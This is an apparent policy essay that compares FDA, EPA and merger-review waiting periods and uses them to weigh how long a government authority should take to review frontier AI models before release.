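A company that wants to test a new drug in people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an investigational new drug application, or IND. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, the IND takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA imposes a "clinical hold" or allows the trial to begin sooner. FDA confirms the date of receipt in writing, so the company knows when the 30 days end.

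This is a waiting period, and if FDA does not respond before it ends, the company has FDA's permission to start the trial. An institutional review board, an ethics committee for research on people, must also explicitly approve the trial, so someone other than the company has agreed to it even if FDA's reviewers run out of time.

*21 CFR 312*, the federal regulation that governs these trials, requires the company to submit a file that includes the trial plan, results from animal and laboratory tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and a brochure informing the doctors involved of the risks. In a first trial, which usually has 20 to 80 participants, FDA concentrates on their safety and doesn't have to decide whether the drug works or is fit for sale.

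That decision comes years later, when the company applies to market the drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that a marketing application can exceed 100,000 pages and that FDA's target for reviewing an ordinary one is 300 days. FDA therefore spends a month reviewing a drug before a few dozen closely watched volunteers take it, and about ten months before anyone with a prescription can. An AI authority could similarly give a limited release a much shorter review than a public one.

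Thirty days would often be too short if FDA had no notice of the application. Before submitting it, a company can meet FDA's reviewers to agree which animal studies the first trial requires, how to design the trial and how to present the data. The regulations provide for these meetings when a drug is for a life-threatening or severely debilitating illness, but FDA also offers them for other drugs. It aims to hold them within 60 days of a request. A company that requests a meeting can easily be in contact with FDA for three months before the first participant takes the drug, so the real lead time can be much longer than 30 days.

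If FDA finds a problem, it can impose a hold that takes effect immediately. The grounds for stopping a first trial include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators and a misleading brochure. FDA can also impose a hold because the IND doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks. A reviewer who can't tell whether a trial is safe can therefore stop it from going ahead by default, without having to prove that it is dangerous.

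Apollo Research lacked the experiments it needed to assess Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator in that position with a similar ground for objection could have stopped the release until someone had done them.

When FDA wrote the current rules in the 1980s, one commenter wanted most holds to take effect only after the company had exhausted its appeals. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains that the hold procedure must suit a review process that gives reviewers "little time to decide". An appeal could easily take longer than 30 days, and the trial would begin in the meantime. However, FDA tries to settle the matter with the company before imposing a hold, unless participants face an immediate and serious risk.

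Once FDA has put a trial on hold, the company can't start it without FDA's permission. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999) confirmed a rule that gives the agency 30 days to reply once the company has answered every issue. Suppose FDA receives an IND on 1 March 2027 and imposes a hold on 29 March because the animal studies were too short. The company runs a longer study and submits a complete answer on 8 September, so FDA must reply by 8 October. If FDA misses that date, the company still can't start the trial, whereas without the hold it could have started on 31 March if FDA had said nothing.

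FDA must give written permission for trials that will enrol people without their informed consent, such as unconscious patients in an emergency. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirement for an IND*, the agency still has 30 days to decide, but the trial can't go ahead if it doesn't respond. This exception is arguably a better precedent for a risky public release of an AI model than the ordinary 30-day rule, because the people affected by the release haven't agreed to take part in a test either.

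The 30-day wait applies only to the start of the research. Once an IND is in effect, the company can change a trial or add another without waiting again, as long as it has informed FDA and the ethics committee has approved. FDA can still impose a hold at any time. This lets researchers respond quickly to what they learn, but the trial under way may differ considerably from the one FDA reviewed.

### Ninety days before a new chemical

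Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's structure, intended uses, expected volume and likely worker exposure, along with any test results the company has. TSCA doesn't generally require the company to run safety tests before it files, so EPA often must estimate hazards from similar substances.

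Until June 2016, a company could start manufacturing a new chemical if EPA took no action within 90 days. Under an amendment that took effect that month, the company may start only if EPA "makes an affirmative determination" on the chemical's risk, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. If EPA finds that the chemical isn't likely to present an unreasonable risk, manufacture can start. If it finds that the chemical may present such a risk, or has too little information to judge, it must issue an order restricting the chemical.

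EPA has usually missed the deadline. In February 2023, GAO reported that EPA typically finished less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022 within 90 days. That figure leaves out notices still waiting when the period ended, and it doesn't measure how late the decisions were. The American Chemistry Council, a trade group with an interest in faster decisions, claims that reviews take up to a year or longer, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*.

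In January 2025 GAO was still citing the figure for 2017 to 2022, and newer information mostly concerns the workload and the causes. EPA's *Statistics New Chemicals Program* puts the recent volume at about 500 submissions a year, each with a 90-day deadline, and EPA also handles exemption requests. If 500 submissions arrive evenly over a year and each takes 90 days, EPA has about 123 open at once. If each takes a year, it has 500 open, so staff have about four times as many files to track and companies asking when to expect an answer.

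Two sets of auditors have blamed EPA's late reviews of new chemicals on its capacity and management. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023), an audit that began after complaints to its hotline, found too few staff to finish reviews on time and incomplete guidance for reviewers. EPA drafted an improvement plan in 2024, but GAO's *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety if Better Managed* faults EPA for failing to consult manufacturers or identify the resources the programme would need. EPA also missed all but one of the later deadlines for its first ten reviews of chemicals already in use.

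GAO's figures therefore don't show whether 90 days is long enough for a well-staffed agency. They are more useful for understanding the default, meaning what happens when the agency misses its deadline. Before 2016, if an overworked EPA let the 90 days run out, the manufacturer could proceed and had no reason to complain. Under current law, the same staff shortage keeps the product off the market. The change shifted the burden of an unfinished review from the people who might be exposed to the chemical to the company that wants to sell it.

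Companies get little compensation when EPA is late. EPA must refund the fee, unless the company caused the delay, and it still has to finish the review. The refund gives EPA a small incentive to be on time, but it takes money from an already underfunded programme.

EPA can extend the 90-day review period to as many as 180 days for good cause. A company can also suspend the period with EPA's agreement, for instance to gather better exposure data. Without such data, EPA might rely on cautious assumptions and impose stricter conditions.

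A suspension gives the reviewer more calendar time but may not leave enough time for the additional work. One factor EPA considers when it prioritizes its files is how much of a risk assessment it might have to redo because the company supplied information late. Suppose a company asks to suspend the period on day 70 and delivers new exposure data three weeks later. The reviewer still has 20 days left. If the data invalidates half the assessment and redoing it takes 40 days, the decision will be late even though the clock stopped while the company prepared its answer.

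### Thirty days before a merger

Before 1976, the American government often learned of a merger only after it had happened. By then the companies might have combined their factories, staff and customer lists, making it hard for a court to restore the two original competitors. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore requires companies to notify the government of large mergers and wait before completing them. Publishing a model's weights is also hard to undo, so legislators would have a similar reason to require developers to wait before doing so.

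The merging companies notify both the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and the two agencies agree on which of them will examine the deal. The waiting period is 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is making a cash offer directly to shareholders. Most mergers raise no competition problem, so the agency lets the period run out.

The companies can also ask for early termination, which lets them complete the merger as soon as the agencies have no concerns. The agencies suspended this practice from February 2021 until early 2025, so even plainly harmless mergers usually had to wait the full period. Early termination adds little work for reviewers, because they have already finished their review. It also lets a legislator set a period long enough for moderately difficult cases without making easy ones wait the full time.

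If the agency has concerns, it can issue a "second request" before the first waiting period expires, demanding more information and often a very large number of internal documents. The waiting period then continues until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, or 10 days for a cash offer. According to the agencies' annual reports, second requests usually affect only about 2 or 3 percent of notified mergers. The other deals could go ahead after a month or less.

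Suppose two companies file on 1 March 2027 and the agency issues a second request on 30 March. The companies take until 2 August to comply, so the waiting period ends on 1 September. They have waited six months and spent a little over four of them answering the request. They control much of that time and have a strong reason to hurry, because they can't merge until they have answered.

The companies can also offer the agency more time. A buyer that thinks a few extra weeks might prevent a second request can withdraw its notification and refile it within two business days without another fee. Refiling starts a new 30-day period. During longer investigations, companies commonly agree not to complete the merger for some weeks after they comply with the second request, partly because an agency short of time may sue to block the deal before it has heard all their arguments.

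When the waiting period ends, the companies may merge unless the agency has persuaded a federal court to stop them. The Act expressly lets the government challenge the merger later, so the end of the period doesn't amount to approval. This power reduces the harm from an inadequate review, although separating merged companies is harder than stopping a merger beforehand.

The system depends on officials recognising the difficult cases within 30 days. They can often tell from the companies' products and market shares, since a merger between firms that don't compete or trade with each other is rarely a concern. An AI authority would need a similarly quick indicator of danger, and a short benchmark could miss a serious capability. Under the British rules on modified organisms, cases are sorted into risk classes before the laboratory files, whereas American merger officials use the second request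 to sort them after filing. The American method suits AI better when a developer doesn't know how capable its model will be.

### Drugs approved just before FDA's deadlines

A fixed review period could do harm if reviewers rush to meet it. The most detailed research on this concerns the FDA's decisions on whether to approve new drugs. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a missed deadline delays the drug, but the agency is under strong pressure to decide on time.

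FDA's pressure to meet deadlines comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Companies agreed to pay fees that let FDA hire more reviewers, and in return FDA accepted a goal of reviewing nine in ten applications within set time limits. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant advance over existing treatments, and 12 months for standard drugs. A 1997 law led FDA to shorten the standard limit to ten months. If the agency repeatedly missed these limits, it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff.

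Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Fourteen percent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

FDA replied that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter conceded that he and his colleagues had omitted "four or five of the black box warnings", but said that FDA's own records had omitted many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures he published in July 2008. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent had a severe problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 others.

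These percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs. With numbers this small, four or five missing warnings greatly affect the comparison. The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from nearly 5:1 to 3:1, which is still large.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, extended the research by separating two questions, the first of which was whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals. Using 1,034 drugs that FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the monthly chance of approval for a drug still under review. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. This peak did not appear before the limits existed.

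Standard drugs are a useful check because their review deadline changed. When the limit was 12 months, approvals peaked in the twelfth month. After it was cut to ten, the chance of approval in the tenth month rose sharply. The decline after the ten-month deadline wasn't statistically significant, but the overall pattern is hard to explain unless reviewers were working to the deadline. A general improvement in FDA's speed would have moved approvals earlier without concentrating them in particular months.

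In a sample of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the two months before the deadline had more safety problems later. Their odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as those of other drugs, and their odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. For example, if 5 percent of other drugs later received a black-box warning, about 15 percent of the near-deadline drugs would. The near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts. Companies discontinued particular dosage forms of them somewhat more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

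Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens in the last stage of a review, when FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. If so, a rushed reviewer may correctly approve a drug but put the wrong dose on the label or leave out an important warning. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained about rushing to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an expert committee than drugs reviewed without deadlines. But when near-deadline drugs were compared with all others, this difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

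The main objection is that difficult applications take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and whatever made them difficult may also cause problems after approval. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. They also matched similar drugs in the two groups, but acknowledged that other differences could remain.

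Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, argue that the analysis omitted obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. With corrected data and additional variables, they found that the link between time pressure and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study and Carpenter was defending a result he had published.

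A longer review may be unable to prevent some safety problems. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) used FDA's internal records on new small-molecule drugs to test whether information available before approval predicted serious safety problems afterward. Drugs with priority status, or with a boxed warning from the start, were more likely to have such problems, but the other easily quantified information that reviewers had generally did not predict them. Schick and colleagues conclude that reviewers may be unable to foresee these problems with current data. The study could still have missed evidence that is hard to quantify, such as a worrying pattern in a trial report.

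*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), which covered 222 drugs and other treatments approved from 2001 through 2010, reported results closer to Carpenter's than to his critics'. Products approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But products that FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. A short review evidently isn't dangerous in itself, and the simplest explanation is that FDA can approve safe, well-documented drugs quickly. This makes it more likely that difficult drugs accumulate near the deadline, as Carpenter's critics argue. The study also includes many of the same drugs as the earlier ones, so it is only partly independent evidence.

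Cohen and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by studying when approvals fall in the calendar year instead of relying on formal deadlines. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 percent of drug approvals came in December, compared with an average of about 7.4 percent for each other month. Approvals also rose at the ends of months. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but neither holiday had that effect elsewhere. Regulators seem to finish pending reviews before a break even when no rule requires it.

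Drugs approved in these periods had more reported side effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The excess was larger for December approvals when the regulator had approved few drugs earlier that year. Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and that American companies didn't time their applications to get a December decision. These findings make it less likely that difficult drugs explain the excess.

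Reports of side effects are an imperfect measure, because a popular drug has more users to report them. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for this in some of their American results. They also concede that quick approvals could benefit patients overall if regulators are usually too cautious.

On the available evidence, deadlines clearly affect when reviewers decide. They probably also make some decisions worse, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

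### Silence, clock stops and bunching in an AI rule

Under a waiting period, like the default in the American AI Security Act, a developer can proceed once the period ends, so a slow authority can't delay it indefinitely. A consent requirement protects the public from a slow authority, because the developer can't proceed until the authority approves. FDA's rule for first trials offers a way to combine the two. A company may proceed with a trial if the agency doesn't respond, but once the agency raises a specific concern, the company needs its approval.

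An understaffed AI authority could misuse such a rule by declaring every submission incomplete on day 29. It should therefore have to give reasons for each objection and reply to the developer's answer within a fixed time. It should also publish which submissions passed without a finished review, so that outsiders can tell whether it was satisfied with a model or never read the submission.

A legislator who prefers to require the regulator's consent has to fund the reviewers first. EPA had to decide on every chemical but lacked the capacity to do so within 90 days, so the deadline became a poor guide to how long companies would wait. A frontier developer in that position would have trouble planning a launch and might prefer a longer deadline that the authority reliably met.

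**Clock stops.** The merger rule gives the reviewer 30 days after the companies have answered, regardless of how much of the first period had passed. An ordinary clock stop gives the reviewer only the days that were left when the clock stopped. The merger rule would usually be better for an AI safety case, because an answer may include new test results or a new checkpoint that takes weeks to examine. For a small clarification, the remaining days would be enough. When an authority asks a question, it could tell the developer which rule applies, so that the developer knows the longest it could wait after answering.

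Both kinds of clock stop also remove the developer's reason to answer slowly, because a late answer delays only the developer's own release. The authority needs limits too, since a reviewer who is behind schedule could keep asking questions to gain time. A rule might allow one stop for a full list of questions, and another only if the answers reveal a new problem.

**Decisions bunched at the deadline.** Bunching would be harder to see under a waiting period than it is at FDA. Even a hurried FDA reviewer has to approve or reject the drug, so researchers can count the decisions. If the waiting period for an AI model expires, there may be no decision to count. Any objections would probably still bunch near the end, leaving the developer little time to act on them.

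An AI authority could reduce this by setting an earlier date for its main findings. In a 30-day review, for example, it might have to send its concerns to the developer by day 20, leaving ten days for the developer's answers. It could also avoid having several deadlines in the same week by letting developers book a review date in advance and ending easy reviews early.

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for drug review: spreading approvals more evenly over the year, and creating a "holding tank", in which some drugs that pass during a busy period get another review before final approval. An AI authority could adapt the holding tank by re-examining models that passed in its busiest weeks. For a model on the developer's own servers, the second review could take place shortly after release, but for open weights it would have to take place before publication.

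## Choosing a length for AI: review time against the cost of waiting

The review periods for drugs, chemicals and mergers reflect the work officials in those fields have to do, so a legislator can't simply borrow one for AI. A better approach is to estimate how long a review of a frontier model would take and weigh that against the drawbacks of waiting.

### A calendar for one imagined model

Suppose a developer needs the authority's consent to release a new flagship model. On the day it finishes the model, it gives the authority the model, its test results and a full safety case. The table illustrates how the review might go. The 20 working days for testing match the example in the EU's Code of Practice, and the other lengths are assumptions.

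| Task | Working days | One task at a time | With overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the file is complete | 5 | Week 1 | Week 1 |
| Test the model | 20 | Weeks 2–5 | Weeks 2–5 |
| Review the documents | 15 | Weeks 6–8 | Weeks 2–4 |
| Consult other agencies and outside experts | 10 | Weeks 9–10 | Weeks 4–5 |
| Put questions to the developer and study the answers | 10 | Weeks 11–12 | Weeks 6–7 |
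| Decide | 5 | Week 13 | Week 8 |
| **Total** | | **65 working days (91 calendar days)** | **40 working days (56 calendar days)** |

In the overlapping version, some staff read the documents while others test the model. The authority consults outsiders in week 4, when its reviewers know what they want to ask. The main round of questions comes after the tests because many will be about the results.

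Neither version fits into 30 or 45 days. The completeness check, the testing and the decision alone take 42 calendar days, leaving three days of a 45-day period for everything else. The overlapping review would barely fit into the 60 days that the American AI Security Act allows if the NSA uses its extension.

The time the developer takes to answer reviewers' questions is the hardest part to predict. If one question requires a new four-week experiment, the total rises from 56 days to 84. Reviewers could avoid some of this delay by sending their questions about the documents in week 3, while the tests are still running.

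METR recently finished a review of comparable depth. It worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, a little over 11 weeks, and published its report a week later, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power and results from unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR was studying how fast the company's models were improving, not whether one of them was safe to release. It also had no statutory deadline, so it might have produced a similar report sooner under a stricter timetable.

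Still, the time seems to have been useful, because METR's view of what might slow future progress changed several times during the review, though it remained unsure of its conclusion. If it had stopped after 30 days, it would have reported one of its earlier views. The 11 weeks also exclude preparation. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the process had begun earlier in the year.

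### How much consultation fits

Two weeks is enough to ask a few chosen experts for comments, but public consultations usually take longer. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, directs American agencies in most cases to allow at least 60 days for comments on a proposed regulation. The UK government's 2008 code on consultation set a norm of at least 12 weeks, which ministers later replaced with whatever length is proportionate. American rules on federal advisory committees, which give agencies outside expert advice, require at least 15 days' public notice of a meeting.

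The next table assumes that the authority needs a week before the consultation to check the file and a week afterwards to decide.

| Consultation | Length | 30-day period | 45-day period | 90-day period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected agencies and experts | 14 days | Barely fits | Fits | Fits |
| Meeting of a US advisory committee | 15 days' notice | Barely fits | Fits | Fits |
| Public comments, as for British work with modified organisms | 30 days | Doesn't fit | Barely fits | Fits |
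| Public comments, as for a US regulation | 60 days | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Public consultation under the old UK norm | 12 weeks | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

The 60-day and 12-week norms were meant for rules and policies that affect many people for years. A public consultation on a single model would probably achieve less, because the public would see only an edited safety case. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anyone commenting on a safety case edited like this would have to guess at the most important parts.

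An authority could instead consult the public once about its benchmarks and risk thresholds, before any particular model arrives. For each model, it would then consult a few experts with clearance to read the full file. This would give the public a say on how much risk is acceptable without adding two months to every release.

### The load on the reviewer

A longer review period also means that more reviews are open at once. On average,

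**reviews under way = submissions per year × length of a review in years.**

Suppose ten developers each submit two models per year. An authority that takes 30 days per review would have about 1.6 reviews under way on average (20 × 30/365). At 45 days it would have about 2.5, and at 90 days about 4.9.

An authority needs the same number of staff for 90-day reviews as for 30-day reviews if the amount of work per review is the same. For example, if each review takes 200 days of one person's work, 20 reviews a year take 4,000 days, or about 18 full-time specialists who each work 220 days a year.

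The longer period helps when several developers submit together. If four models arrive in the same week and the authority has 30 days (about 21 working days), it needs 38 specialists. With 90 days it needs about 13, so a team of 18 could manage. A small authority therefore has good reason to want a longer period, provided it doesn't use the extra time to do more work on each model.

The American testing centre, US CAISI, would struggle to do even 20 reviews a year. The centre, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Spending all of it on 20 reviews would allow $500,000 for each. At the prices EquiStamp's head quoted for unpublished software flaws, that would buy five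 to ten flaws for a hacking test and leave nothing for staff or computing power. The centre could reuse such a test on several models, but it also has other work.

A bill before the House, H.R. 9363, would give the centre $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre would need. Money may not be enough. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people with the necessary skills can easily earn more in the private sector. The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that one lasted four days and his successor three months.

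UK AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. These ratios imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $60 million to $80 million.

The difference may already affect what reviewers find. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that US CAISI found. But developers write these reports and may omit some of what a government tells them in confidence. US CAISI's findings are no longer available for comparison because White House officials told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House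 Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Both bills in Congress would have the NSA do the reviews, so the centre's budget isn't enough to tell whether the federal government could meet a deadline. It does show how little the government has spent on its main civilian team for this work. Buhl and colleagues expect reviews to be more prompt and thorough if a requirement covers only a few developers. That advantage would disappear if every training run or minor version needed its own review.

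### What a delay costs

One way to estimate the cost of waiting is to ask how far the technology moves in the meantime. METR measures progress by the task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. Suppose this horizon doubles every four months, in line with recent estimates. It then grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *d*/122 in *d* days, which gives:

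- 1.2 in 30 days
- 1.3 in 45 days
- 1.7 in 90 days
- 2.8 in 180 days.

If a developer waits 90 days to release a model that can do ten-hour tasks, a rival that doesn't wait could by then release one that can do 17-hour tasks.

Models also don't stay in first place for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Through June 2026, the median time a model spent in first place was about seven weeks. If a developer had to wait 90 days, or almost 13 weeks, a model that would have ranked first when it was finished would usually be overtaken before its release, unless rivals had to wait too. Even a 30-day wait is more than half of the median time in first place.

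METR's November report has newer evidence about the pace of progress, although it doesn't update the seven-week figure. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the company's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in 90 days as it used to make in about 170. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

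When AI progresses faster, developers lose more with each day they wait, but more can also go wrong if nobody reviews a model. WSOC-TV reports that UK AISI believes, though not with certainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Anyone who agrees with him will count part of the delay as a benefit.

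#### Why 90 days of waiting is not 90 days of lost progress

A wait before release delays public access, but the developer's research continues. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models: one finished training in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Staff said they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model. METR treated these informal answers as very weak evidence, but they at least show that staff were using a model the public didn't have. thezvi's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the recent acceleration is visible only when the internal models are included.

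If every developer has to wait, the delay also doesn't accumulate. Suppose an industry releases a better model every 60 days and a law then imposes a 90-day wait. The next release comes 90 days late, but later ones still arrive 60 days apart. If task horizons double every four months, the public would always have models with horizons about 40% shorter than without the law. That percentage would grow only if developers needed revenue or feedback from one release to build the next.

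A wait before a developer uses a model in its own research also slows work on the next model. This is why the 60-day wait that Gould and Bostock modelled would cause a delay more than twice as long. Legislators could therefore require a longer wait before public release than before internal research use while slowing technical progress by the same amount. But a wait before public release would protect against fewer risks, because some of the danger comes from internal use.

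The added delay is also shorter than the lead time if the developer would have spent some of those days testing the model anyway. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 28 days before releasing it. If OpenAI had submitted its documents the day METR got access, a 30-day rule would have delayed the release by two days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 12 days after Apollo Research received its first checkpoint, so the same rule would have added 18 days if Anthropic had submitted its documents with that checkpoint.

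Companies lose money when they hold models back. Scripps News quotes Amodei on "costly delays" to Anthropic's internal and commercial launches. But customers can keep paying for the old model during a review, so the company loses only the extra revenue the new one would have earned. That amount would be small for a modest upgrade but could be very large for a model that does something no earlier model could.

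### Objections to a long wait

David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation. In his September essay, Amodei describes how his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delaying the model that makes those discoveries by even a few months would mean many more deaths.

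But medical researchers could use a model during the wait before its public release. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may need to write safety cases for specific applications of very capable models instead of for general release. A safety case for 50 hospitals and laboratories with vetted staff would raise fewer questions than one for the general public. The authority could review that case first and let those users begin while it examined the public release.

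The same approach would help with security. Anthropic, for example, first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. A change that only adds protection to the model itself, such as a filter against a new jailbreak, should take effect immediately, as urgent safety measures do offshore, and the developer should report it to the authority afterwards.

#### Competition from abroad

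Delaying American developers could help developers in other countries. Amodei thinks American companies usually lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months. If the lead is that long, a 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of it, and a 30-day delay a twelfth to a sixth. The gap is smaller on some tasks. Straight Arrow News reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat the most advanced American models at some coding work, though Moonshot itself said that the model still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

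A wait before public release mainly reduces the American lead in sales, particularly since American companies are already turning to cheaper Chinese models. It does not reduce the developer's internal lead in research, and the government can have the model for defence during the review. A country can limit the loss of sales by making foreign developers wait too before selling in its market, but this would be hard to enforce if the foreign developer had published the weights. The Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, but abandoned the idea over concerns that it would stifle innovation.

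Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports the opposite worry about competition at home, with some critics concerned that tighter rules could favour established AI companies. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, which a company with 60 staff couldn't do. A capability threshold would exempt most small companies, but one that reached the frontier would find the paperwork much harder than Anthropic would. The authority could help with templates and early advice, but it shouldn't accept weaker evidence, because a small company's model could be just as dangerous.

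#### Secrets and leaks

Developers may fear that commercial secrets will leak from the authority. McCandlish said information was redacted from METR's report because it was commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check.

METR's review also offers a partial answer, since METR saw the evidence before Anthropic edited it for the public. An authority could have the same access and publish only its conclusions. But it would be better if the authority had the final say on what to publish, so that a developer couldn't remove an embarrassing finding by calling it a secret. The length of the review matters less here than where the material is kept. Ninety days of testing on the developer's own secured machines may be safer than 30 days with a copy of the weights on government computers.

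#### Models that change during the review

A document can become outdated during a long review. In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. A later report, on Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. In early November, METR estimated 1.9, partly because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A safety case that relied on the September figure would have underestimated the pace of progress less than two months later.

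A shorter period doesn't entirely solve this problem, because a developer may change its model even in the last week of a 30-day review. The authority needs to know about changes during a review of any length, but it has more of them to follow in a longer one.

#### The objection that no wait is enough

Some critics think the length of the wait is irrelevant. Common Dreams quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control" and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. On this view, if nobody can show that such a system is safe, 180 days of review would only delay the disaster. This is a strong argument against letting such a system go ahead when the review period ends, but it is less persuasive against a consent rule, under which the authority could refuse for as long as the safety case remained unconvincing. However, a consent rule would work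 only if the authority were willing to refuse, perhaps repeatedly and under political pressure, while a ban would not depend on that willingness.

### Rolling submission and a final update

The imagined review took 56 days because the developer submitted everything at the end. If the developer submits each document when it is ready, the authority can do much of the review while the model is still in development. The developer could follow a schedule like this one.

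| Days before release | The developer submits | The authority's work |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Security and safeguard plans, test plans and a draft of the safety argument | Checks for gaps, chooses experts and sends its first questions |
| 60 | Results from an early checkpoint, and access to it | Builds and tries out its evaluations |
| 30 | The version it intends to release, and the full safety case | Repeats the important tests, consults the experts and settles open questions |
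| 7 | An update on everything that has changed | Checks whether the safety case still holds, then decides |

The authority has 90 days to review the case, but the developer has to hold a finished model for only 30 days. Evaluators get about seven and a half weeks between their first access and the final update, more than the 20 working days in the EU Code.

Rolling submission has drawbacks. The developer has to name a probable release date three months ahead, perhaps while pre-training is still running. If the model turns out very differently from the plan, some of the early work is useless. Reviewers who have spent weeks improving a developer's draft may also find it hard to reject the final version. Buhl and colleagues warn that the subjective judgements in safety-case reviews leave more room for undue favours. Someone who hasn't worked on the drafts should therefore probably make the decision.

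The final update could be short. It would identify the exact version to be released, list the changes since the full submission, report new results from the most important tests, and state whether any claim in the safety case had changed. In most cases an official could read it in a day and use the rest of the week to check one or two results.

A developer could withhold bad news until the update, when the authority has only a week left. The authority should therefore be able to extend the period by, say, 20 working days, enough for a full round of tests, if the update contains something important, such as a new dangerous capability or a safeguard that no longer works. The developer could avoid the extension by reporting the problem as soon as it found it.

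### Shorter and longer periods for different releases

With risk classes like those for modified organisms, the authority could spend most of its time on the few releases that need it. Suppose it receives 20 submissions a year: ten small updates with a seven-day check, seven ordinary new models with a 30-day review, and three models with new dangerous capabilities and a 90-day review. The average number of reviews under way would be (10 × 7 + 7 × 30 + 3 × 90)/365, or about 1.5. That is slightly less than if every submission took 30 days, even with the longer reviews for the three most dangerous models.

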